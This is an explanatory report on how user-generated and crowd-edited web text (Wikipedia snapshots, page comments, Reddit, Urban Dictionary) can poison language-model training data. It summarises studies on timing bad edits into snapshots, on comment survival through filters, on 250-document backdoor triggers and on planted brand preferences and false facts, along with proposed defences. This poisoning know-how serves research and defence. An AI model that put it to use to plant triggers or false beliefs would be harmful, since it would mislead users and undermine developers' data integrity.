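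Wikipedia's editors let the project continue, but decided that a translator who received four valid warnings within six months about text that its sources didn't support would be blocked after one more example. Editors could then delete the translator's work unless somebody took responsibility for it. The association added a second chatbot to compare each translation with the original. This may catch sentences that the first chatbot added, but it can't confirm that a book supports a claim without access to the book.

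### Editing for a client or a cause

People who edit for a client often don't need to invent anything. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had hired middlemen to change Wikipedia pages for its clients. A former employee of a PR firm told the Bureau that the question had been "how we could keep doing it without getting caught".

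The Bureau wrote in a later newsletter, *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, that the clients included the state of Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a failing billion-dollar philanthropy project. The subcontractors broke Wikipedia's terms by not disclosing that they were working for Portland. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry*, citing the Bureau's findings, reports that they buried references to critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

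This kind of editing works by removing material or moving it further down the page, so checking the remaining sentences wouldn't expose it, because every one of them could be true. A model trained on the article would still be trained on any critical reports elsewhere in the corpus, but the Wikipedia summary would leave them out. How much this matters probably depends on how well known the subject is.

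Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them, according to the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026). That fits what is known about hoaxes, since crude ones disappear within an hour. But the Bureau used the title of its later newsletter to point out that misinformation is hard to publish on Wikipedia, and the PR firm's need for middlemen and secrecy to bury a paragraph is some evidence for that.

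Groups also edit for political causes, where the facts are more disputed. In October 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, complained in *Damage Done* that the work of banned Wikipedia editors remained unreviewed. The league has a stake in these disputes, so its judgement about which edits are biased needs checking against other sources. Its claim that the work remained unreviewed is plausible, because banning an account does not by itself undo its edits. In Zhemao's case, volunteers had to go through her changes separately.

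A heated dispute isn't proof of an organised campaign. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide" as not neutral and suggested a different opening. Other editors, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, told him to argue his case like anyone else. Wilmot also reports that chatbots' reliance on Wikipedia has spurred on the site's critics. That reliance gives paid editors a reason to care about the text too, since a change may now reach people who never open the page.

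### Bad edits caught in a snapshot

Volunteers can remove an edit from the live site within minutes, but it stays in any copy someone made while it was up. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether someone could exploit this on purpose.

Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots so that developers don't have to crawl the live site. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each copy took nearly a day but followed a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A bad edit made shortly before then could end up in the snapshot even if a volunteer reversed it soon afterwards.

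The researchers examined 18 months of past Wikipedia edits, rather than making their own, to see how long volunteers took to reverse bad ones. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers then combined these delays with the uncertainty in timing an edit, since one made too early might be reversed before the copy and one made too late would miss it. They estimated that 6.5% of English articles were exposed.

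That figure means that if someone made one well-timed bad edit to every article, about 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. In practice, Wikipedia would block the accounts long before they finished. For someone targeting only one article, 6.5% is closer to the average chance of success on one attempt, and that person could try again. The researchers made cautious assumptions about timing, so the true chance may be higher.

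The same analysis of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were more exposed than English, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, an early example of such a model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

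Bad edits can get into a snapshot without any planning. Carlini and colleagues estimate that vandalism on English Wikipedia takes about 2.5 hours to detect on average. If vandals made 100 bad edits an hour, a snapshot taken at any moment would include about 250 of them.

By the same reasoning, most of the fake articles in a snapshot will come from the small group of long-lived hoaxes that got past the first review. With two snapshots a month, a hoax that lasts one hour has about a 1 in 365 chance of appearing in one, while a hoax that lasts a year appears in all 24.

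Carlini and colleagues proposed, as one of two defences, that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could time an edit to just before an article is copied. If volunteers need 2.5 hours to find a bad edit and the copying takes 24 hours, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from an edit made at a random time. The defence would work less well if the same person kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

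The other defence is for Wikipedia to hold the copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time before releasing it. On the English edition, about 50% of the bad edits that volunteers catch are reversed within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share of these edits left in the copy from about 50% to about 10%.

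Waiting helps only if somebody notices the error, so it would help least on the editions with the fewest readers. A one-day delay would not have helped with the invented silver mine at Kashin, which stayed up for years.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The fixes Carlini and colleagues report address a different problem, in six collections of image links. A developer who is a customer of Wikimedia Enterprise could act without waiting for Wikimedia, by taking a snapshot, watching the live feed of edits for a day or two and applying any reversals to the snapshot before training.

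Deleted hoaxes can also reach a model from other websites. Most of the hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied are no longer in Wikipedia's public history, but Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes* offers a smaller set that is still available elsewhere, including on sites that preserve deleted articles. A general web crawl could pick up these copies years after Wikipedia's editors deleted the originals.

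Researchers could use that set to test whether a current model repeats known hoaxes, but famous examples would make poor questions. A model may correctly call Jar'Edo Wens a fake only because its training data included news stories about the hoax. Obscure hoaxes would be more informative, as long as the test also included newly invented names. Chatbots sometimes describe nonexistent things that never appeared in their training data, and the invented names would show how often that happens.

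## How much planted text survives into a corpus, and how much changes a model?

According to one estimate, if someone tried to plant a comment on every page a crawler visits, about 0.13% of those pages would reach a training corpus with the planted text still in them. How much text it takes to change a model depends on the intended change. A few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish after a secret phrase. Shifting a model's preference between two well-known brands took far more text, and most of the shift disappeared when researchers trained the model further as a chatbot.

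None of these experiments used a crowd-voted site. The estimate covers comments on ordinary web pages, and the models were much smaller than those used in current chatbots.

### From a comment to a corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which applies only to pages that got through the step before:

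P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first step, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

They replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with planted ones, because posting on real sites could have harmed the sites or their users. Each planted comment was a question and answer averaging 37.5 words in total. They then ran the extraction software that DCLM's developers used, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

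Finally, they applied the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Basic rules removed pages with faults such as too much repetition or too many symbols. A language filter kept only English pages, and a quality classifier removed pages that scored below a threshold for their topic. The table shows what would happen to a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
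|---|---:|---:|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the basic rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The whole chain is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

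Most of the losses have little to do with what the planted comment says. The filters judge a page as a whole, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 5.5% for planted comments. Having a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, with the filters' results as feedback, did not significantly improve survival.

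Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in saved pages. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The researchers tested this by having a model paraphrase pages that had passed the filters. Paraphrasing removed strange text much more often than it removed fluent false claims. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%.

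### What the 0.13% leaves out

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. Since the filters discard most pages, the planted pages would make up more than 0.13% of what remains. But each would contain only a few dozen planted words, whereas a Wikipedia article is entirely Wikipedia's text.

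The first step also makes the estimate too high, because many sites that show comments require an account to post one. In another count from the same crawl, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted them without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

HalfLife also doesn't account for moderators or spam filters that delete a comment before a crawler arrives. The researchers acknowledge that defences they couldn't see in a saved page may make their figure too high. Someone who posted only on English-language pages would lose fewer comments to the language filter, which would raise the figure. The researchers tested only one set of filters, so other developers' filters could give a different result.

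### A secret phrase and 250 documents

Even a very low survival rate could matter if a few planted documents are enough to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A trigger phrase brings out behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show.

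With 100 documents, the trigger didn't work. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally without it.

The size of the corpus made little difference. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest models', yet the trigger worked about equally well. A developer can't count on a bigger corpus to weaken the effect of this kind of planted text.

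At HalfLife's rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 crawled pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 documents into a corpus. Most of those pages have no comments, so only about 6,400 of the attempts could lead to a post. Graf and colleagues consider this number feasible for automated posting.

However, the 190,000 figure isn't a measurement of what it takes to change a model, because the two studies planted different kinds of text. The documents in the trigger experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would be enough. Gibberish also rarely survives rewriting, as the paraphrasing test showed.

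A hidden trigger is also very different from a false belief. Ordinary users would almost never type the trigger phrase, so they wouldn't see its effect. Nothing else in the corpus indicates what should follow the phrase, which may be partly why the same number of documents works at every size. A false claim about Renault competes with all the other text about Renault, and a larger corpus contains more of that text.

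### Teaching a model to prefer a brand

Graf and colleagues tested this harder task with three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company. They used 40 for training and 20 for testing.

The experiment used models of five sizes, pretrained on web text from Dolma 3. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, a share called the poison rate in the paper and the dose here. After pretraining, each model went through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good responses. These examples contained no planted text.

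The researchers measured preference by comparing the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and 100% means the model always favours the planted brand. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above a model of the same size trained without planted text.

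| Parameters | Pretraining, 0.001% dose | 0.01% | 0.1% | Instruction tuning, 0.001% dose | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

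In the largest model, the 0.1% dose raised the preference by 19.0 points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points (14%) remained after instruction tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift.

It is unclear how much of the remaining 2.6-point shift is real. The results seem quite noisy, since each figure is based on only 60 test questions and a dose 100 times smaller left almost the same shift, 2.3 points. But all 15 shifts after instruction tuning were positive, which would be unlikely if the planted text had no lasting effect. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the three figures in each row are compared with the same clean model.

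The results above come from planted text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. The researchers also tried labelling the parts "Q:" and "A:", or leaving out the labels. After pretraining, all three versions shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18 to 19 points at the 0.1% dose. After instruction tuning, a shift of 2.2 points remained for the question-and-answer version and none for the unlabelled version (−0.3). The unlabelled version looks most like an ordinary comment, so a real comment campaign might have even less lasting effect than the table suggests.

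Even the smallest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, which trained on about 52 billion. If the examples were about as long as the comments in the survival test, that would be around 10,000 comments, or 40 times the 250 documents in the trigger experiment. At HalfLife's rate, getting that many comments into the corpus would take attempts on nearly 8 million crawled pages. The 0.1% dose would take 100 times as many.

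There were also only 40 different training examples for each pair of brands, so each example would have appeared about 260 times even at the smallest dose. Removing duplicate pages wouldn't catch the same comment under 260 different articles, but removing duplicate paragraphs might.

### What later training removes

An earlier experiment gave more reason to worry that planted preferences last. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. They then instruction-tuned the models and trained them on preference pairs.

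They tried to plant four kinds of behaviour. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was preferring certain products or getting certain factual comparisons wrong, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. All except compliance with harmful requests persisted through the later training.

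For the fourth kind, Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and the finished models consistently leaned towards the planted answers. Graf and colleagues found that this kind of effect had mostly disappeared in their larger models. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results, including the instruction-tuning data and the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model on about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 in the newer study. No one appears to have tested which difference matters, so it is unclear how well a planted preference would last in a current chatbot.

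People sometimes cite the 2024 paper for the claim that 0.001% of the training data is enough to change a model. That figure applies only to the gibberish trigger, since the researchers didn't test the other behaviours at doses that low.

They argued that a 0.1% dose was realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the first Olmo models. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia was exposed to well-timed edits. If planted text replaced all of that, it would make up roughly 0.27% of the training data. A realistic campaign about one product would be far smaller.

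Planted triggers seem to last better than planted preferences. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a trigger survived clean later training and grew stronger as models increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, though its effect was faint with 2,500 planted documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250, but that may be too few for a more complicated behaviour or one that has to survive later training.

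Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish trigger would survive realistic chatbot training. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted text.

The difference may arise because chatbot training includes many ordinary questions and requests for advice, which could weaken a planted opinion, but almost never includes a secret trigger phrase. If so, extra training would defend better against planted opinions than against triggers. The defence would still be incomplete, since the evidence on opinions comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

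### False facts and the answers built on them

Most experiments with false facts start with a finished model and train it further on false documents. This takes much less compute than pretraining a model, but the planted text makes up a larger share of the new training text than it would of a pretraining corpus. It also comes near the end of training, when little other text follows to counteract it. The results show what a model can learn, but they probably overstate the effect the same documents would have in pretraining.

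Even under these conditions, a single document usually does little. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

A model that gives a false answer doesn't always use it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 for each country. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

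The researchers then had a simple program play a game in which it picked a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. The program picked the false capital just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained the same way on true statements. Asking a model directly about a planted fact can therefore greatly exaggerate its effect on decisions.

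A direct question can also miss some of the damage. With one model, Gemma-2-9B, the program's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often. In most of the additional mistakes it chose other cities, apparently because a mixture of true and false answers had led it to cards that neither answer supported.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arson arrests. After training on 100 passages from such posts, 15 of a model's 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests. The number fell to 3 with training on corrected versions of the posts, and to 1 with neutral text.

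Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, so the story could appear when a user only asked for an account of the fires. But the false posts made up 1.76% of the training text, nearly 18 times the largest share in the brand experiment. This experiment shows that a false story can spread to answers without a trigger, but not how many posts it would take in pretraining.

Many invented entries are jokes, but a model trained on them may not learn to treat them as jokes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested the effect of clearly labeling training documents as false. The labels made the model less likely to treat outrageous claims as true but had little or no effect with plausible ones, even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. An obviously absurd Urban Dictionary entry may therefore do less harm than a believable one, and a comment calling the believable one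 fake may not help much.

### Why rare subjects are most exposed

A planted document makes up a larger share of the text on its subject when few other documents cover that subject. If a corpus contains ten accurate documents about a small software library and someone adds ten false ones, half of its documents about the library are false. Ten false documents about Microsoft Windows would be a tiny fraction of the millions on that subject.

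Models also know less about rare subjects to begin with. For each of a set of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

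These counts overstate how often the corpus gave the answer. The researchers checked a sample of 300 documents by hand and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents might include three or four that gave the answer.

People in a similar test did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare subjects are not simply harder. The researchers also removed the relevant documents for a selection of questions and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what was left. It did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus when the questions had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. This is good evidence that many of the full-corpus model's correct answers depended on those documents.

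*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when models were trained further on new documents, their knowledge of rarely mentioned people and places improved only slightly and briefly. The models never learned about some of these people and places at all. A model may learn just as little from planted text that appears in only ten or so documents.

On a rarely covered subject, it therefore takes fewer planted documents to outnumber the honest ones, but probably no fewer to teach a model anything. One invented entry about an obscure village will usually have no effect on the model. The risk is greater when a subject has little honest text and the same false claim appears many times, which could happen if other sites repeat an entry or someone posts it in many places.

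Models have some protection against false text when true and false versions are equally common. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In its main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In a variation where the wrong answers followed a pattern the models could learn, the models still preferred the correct answer to the specific wrong one.

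That protection may not extend to slang. A model can learn the correct answer to a mathematical problem partly from other problems that follow the same rules. Apart from the definitions themselves, very little in a corpus would show what a new slang word means. If five people define it falsely and five correctly, the model may be no more likely to learn the correct definition than a false one.

An invented word is the extreme case, because there is no honest text about it. It resembles a trigger phrase in this respect, so the number of entries needed might not grow much with the corpus. The damage would usually be small, because few people would ask about a word that nobody uses. A real but little-known company, medicine or person is a more worrying target, because people have reasons to ask about it.

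The format of dictionary entries may also help a model learn them. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model with about 1 billion parameters answered more accurately when its training documents named the relevant people or things. Dictionary entries normally do this, since each one starts with the word it explains. A forum comment like "it's much better than the other one" gives a model less to learn from.

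Very few subjects get most of the mentions, even within a familiar category. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data for a model with 13 billion parameters. A small group, including the United States and France, appeared very often, and most appeared far less.

In the same study, how often a country was mentioned had a correlation of 0.62 with its area (both on a logarithmic scale). A model could therefore use the number of mentions as a rough guide to which of two countries is larger. If models use similar shortcuts for products, many posts about a little-known brand could make it seem more important, even if none of them made a false claim. This is speculative, because the study measured countries rather than products.

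Languages with little writing online have the same problem across every subject. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text may more easily saturate what is available in them. One person can add a great deal of text, as someone did on the Scots Wikipedia without meaning any harm.

### What would differ on a voted site

No one appears to have used a method like HalfLife to measure how well planted text survives on a crowd-voted site. The differences below are inferences from how these sites work and from the studies of ordinary web pages.

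The biggest difference is probably access, since only 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, while nearly every page on Urban Dictionary or Stack Overflow exists to hold text from users. If an entry always got onto the site and the other steps stayed the same, its chance of reaching the corpus would be 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. That is about 30 times the chance for a random web page, but the same as for an ordinary page with comments. Any entries that moderators reject, or remove before anyone copies the site, would lower that chance.

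Extraction might also favour these sites. The software is designed to keep a page's main content, which on these sites is the definition or answer, so it is less likely to discard that text than a comment at the bottom of an article. Using a snapshot or licensed copy may avoid this step altogether.

Filtering probably affects some sites more than others. Common quality classifiers favour question-and-answer text, so a planted answer on Stack Overflow may be more likely to survive than a comment under a news story. A minimum-length rule might remove an Urban Dictionary page with two short definitions before the classifier scores it.

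A low score would keep a planted entry out of a corpus only if the site or a developer removes low-scoring text, and the group that planted the entry may be able to add enough votes to prevent its removal. If neither filters by score, the group would gain little from voting, except that a higher position could lead more people to repeat the entry elsewhere.

A large campaign on one site would also be harder to hide. At a 4% survival rate, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take more than 6,000 entries. Readers would probably notice that many Urban Dictionary entries promoting the same product, though they might miss one odd comment on each of 6,000 websites. A campaign about an obscure subject could be smaller, but its entries would also stand out more.

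Later training may offer less protection when it uses text or votes from the same site. The brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment faded during instruction tuning on clean examples. But if a developer made preference pairs from answers that a voting ring had promoted, training on them could reinforce the planted preference. None of the experiments here planted matching text in both stages of training, so the size of that effect is unknown.

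## Which communities are over-represented, and where does it show in models?

Even when nobody manipulates votes, a model learns most from the people who write the most. The clearest traces come from very small groups. A few Reddit users who spent years posting numbers got their usernames into GPT-2's vocabulary, and some later models inherited them. There is weaker evidence that larger communities have influenced how models explain things or what they make up. Slang tests suggest that smaller communities can also be under-represented, because models often miss meanings used mainly in those communities. Leaving the sites where they write out of the training data could make this worse.

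### Who writes the text

A group is over-represented when its share of the text is larger than its share of the people who speak the language. Suppose 1% of English speakers are programmers, but they write 10% of the text a developer collects. If a quality classifier then keeps programmers' pages three times as often as everyone else's, their share rises to 25%. DCLM's classifier may have had a similar effect, since it raised the shares of Stack Overflow, Hacker News and a physics forum.

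The writers' age, sex and country are much harder to establish, because a developer who copies a site usually gets usernames at most. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) notes that Urban Dictionary provides no reliable information about who writes its entries. A survey of a site's visitors would only partly solve this, because the people who read a site may differ from those who write it. A site could have equal numbers of male and female readers and still get most of its entries from a few hundred men.

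One person can write a lot of a site's text. The Reddit user davidjl123 made 163,477 posts in r/counting, a subreddit where people count upwards one number at a time, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. That is about 340 eight-hour days at one post a minute. One person can have even more influence on a small wiki, as did the teenager who wrote a large part of the Scots Wikipedia.

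### Usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes as tokens. It then finds the neighbouring pair of tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

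The method for choosing a model's tokens only counts how often strings occur, so a username can get a token as easily as a word can. In 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* drew attention to strings that made OpenAI's models behave strangely, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traced these and several other usernames to the "Hall of Counters", a leaderboard of r/counting's most active members.

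The vocabulary supports this. Byte-pair encoding numbers its tokens roughly in the order it creates them. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, "TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The encoding created the full username almost immediately after "TheNitrome", which suggests that "TheNitrome" hardly ever occurred outside the username.

It is less clear which file the names came from. Readers of the original post suggested a collection of Reddit comments, or a GitHub file from the program that updated the leaderboard. In either case, the names became tokens because their owners posted so much, and votes may have played no part.

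A token is useful only if it also appears in the model's training data. Training adjusts each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, as the token appears in different contexts. OpenAI apparently built the vocabulary from text where these usernames were common, then trained the model on text where they were rare. *Glitch Token Catalog* searched OpenWebText, the public recreation of GPT-2's training data, for every GPT-2 token and found that most of the rare or missing ones it tested caused errors. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives a count of 0 for both "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan".

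When someone typed one of these names, the model therefore received an embedding that training had barely changed. ChatGPT would evade the question, stop early or answer about a different word. Willison reports that GPT-4 read "davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". One user found that ChatGPT sometimes treated the counters' names as numbers, which would make sense if its training data had included a few of those names in counting threads. OpenAI patched ChatGPT on 14 February 2023, and the fault has mostly disappeared from later models.

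Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested the explanation on many models. In each model, they picked the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained. They then tried to get the model to produce each of these tokens, using repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance every time.

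| Model | Vocabulary | Under-trained tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from its training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX had very few under-trained tokens because its developers used the same dataset to build the vocabulary and train the model. OLMo reused that vocabulary with different training data and had far more. "SolidGoldMagikarp", the token most associated with the problem, failed the test in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2, the model it came from.

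This is strong evidence that a tiny community influenced the token vocabulary, because names like these are very unlikely to have become tokens any other way. The practical harm was small, since few people ask a chatbot about SolidGoldMagikarp. Other under-trained tokens came from the game Puzzle & Dragons, Minecraft error logs and online shops. *Glitch Token Catalog* traced one family of garbled characters to old comments on a single site, archive.org, which contained more than 600,000 of them.

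### Spam in newer vocabularies

Newer vocabularies have had a similar problem on a larger scale, although the text came from spam rather than crowd-voted sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary OpenAI used for models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Of its more than 1,600 Chinese tokens longer than two characters, they classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 about pornography.

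GPT-4o could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens and repeat 54.2% of them. For normal tokens, the figures were 88.0% and 96.0%. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary contained none of the polluted tokens, explained 72.2% of the same strings and repeated all of them, partly because its tokenizer broke them into more familiar pieces.

The polluted share was much lower for other developers' models, at 1.0% for recent Qwen models and 0.17% for DeepSeek's. Cleaning the data takes more than blocking a list of bad sites, because legitimate pages can also contain spam. In a public collection of web text, the researchers found an ordinary Chinese news page with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times at the top and bottom.

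Zhang and colleagues also used token numbers to estimate how common the spam was. More frequent strings get lower numbers, and the researchers used public datasets to work out how number relates to frequency. They estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. This estimate is rough because a token's number reflects the text used to build the vocabulary, which can differ from the text used to train the model, as it did in the r/counting case.

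A model's embeddings offer a more direct clue. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025) used the embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight model to argue that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that an embedding's size also depends on several other things, so it can't settle the question alone.

### Explanations that come out too simple

Reddit's r/ExplainLikeImFive may have influenced how GPT-4 explains things. In *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked GPT-4 "why" questions and told it to answer for someone with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level then judged which level each answer suited. This part of the study covered 400 questions, with three judges for each answer.

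GPT-4's answers matched the intended level about half the time. For comparison, the researchers found web explanations at each level for 40 of the questions, and 79% of these matched. They took the elementary ones from r/ExplainLikeImFive.

Judges found some answers meant for high school or graduate readers elementary. The questions that produced these answers were significantly more similar to r/ExplainLikeImFive questions than the other questions were (p < 0.05). Joshi and colleagues suggest that when a question closely resembles those that usually get simple answers, GPT-4 answers simply even if the user asks for something more advanced.

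However, the kind of question could explain both findings. People tend to ask the subreddit about everyday things, such as why the sky is blue, and these questions may get simple answers everywhere. GPT-4 might have simplified the same answers even if it had never seen the subreddit. Testing this would require training two similar models, one with the subreddit's text and one without it, and comparing their explanations.

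GPT-4's explanations in general don't fit the subreddit especially well either. Judges thought most of its answers suited high school readers, and when the researchers specified no level, its answers most resembled the high school ones. If r/ExplainLikeImFive strongly affected all of GPT-4's explanations, one might expect them to be simpler.

Answers at the wrong level can still be unhelpful, particularly to experts. In a separate test, people with graduate degrees in physics judged whether GPT-4's explanations taught them something new that they could connect to what they already knew. They found an explanation at their own level informative for only 19% of questions.

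The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, before DCLM's classifier came out. The effect could be stronger in models whose developers used that classifier, which favours text like the subreddit's, or weaker in newer models because they follow instructions better.

### Fiction that looks like a report

A chatbot might repeat fiction from the SCP Foundation wiki's imitation reports, and its user might take it for fact. Many of the reports contain no statement that they are fiction. A person who reads one on the wiki can see what kind of site it is, but a model may receive only the text. Because readers vote weak stories off the site, a copy of it holds mostly the more convincing ones.

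In July 2025, an entrepreneur posted a video about a hidden system that he believed was harming people, along with screenshots of long exchanges with ChatGPT. Futurism reported that people who saw the screenshots thought they were clearly inspired by the SCP wiki. Futurism's *Down the Rabbit Hole* called the likeness striking. The Daily Dot noted that the entrepreneur himself used the same style, with terms such as "recursion" and "containment measures".

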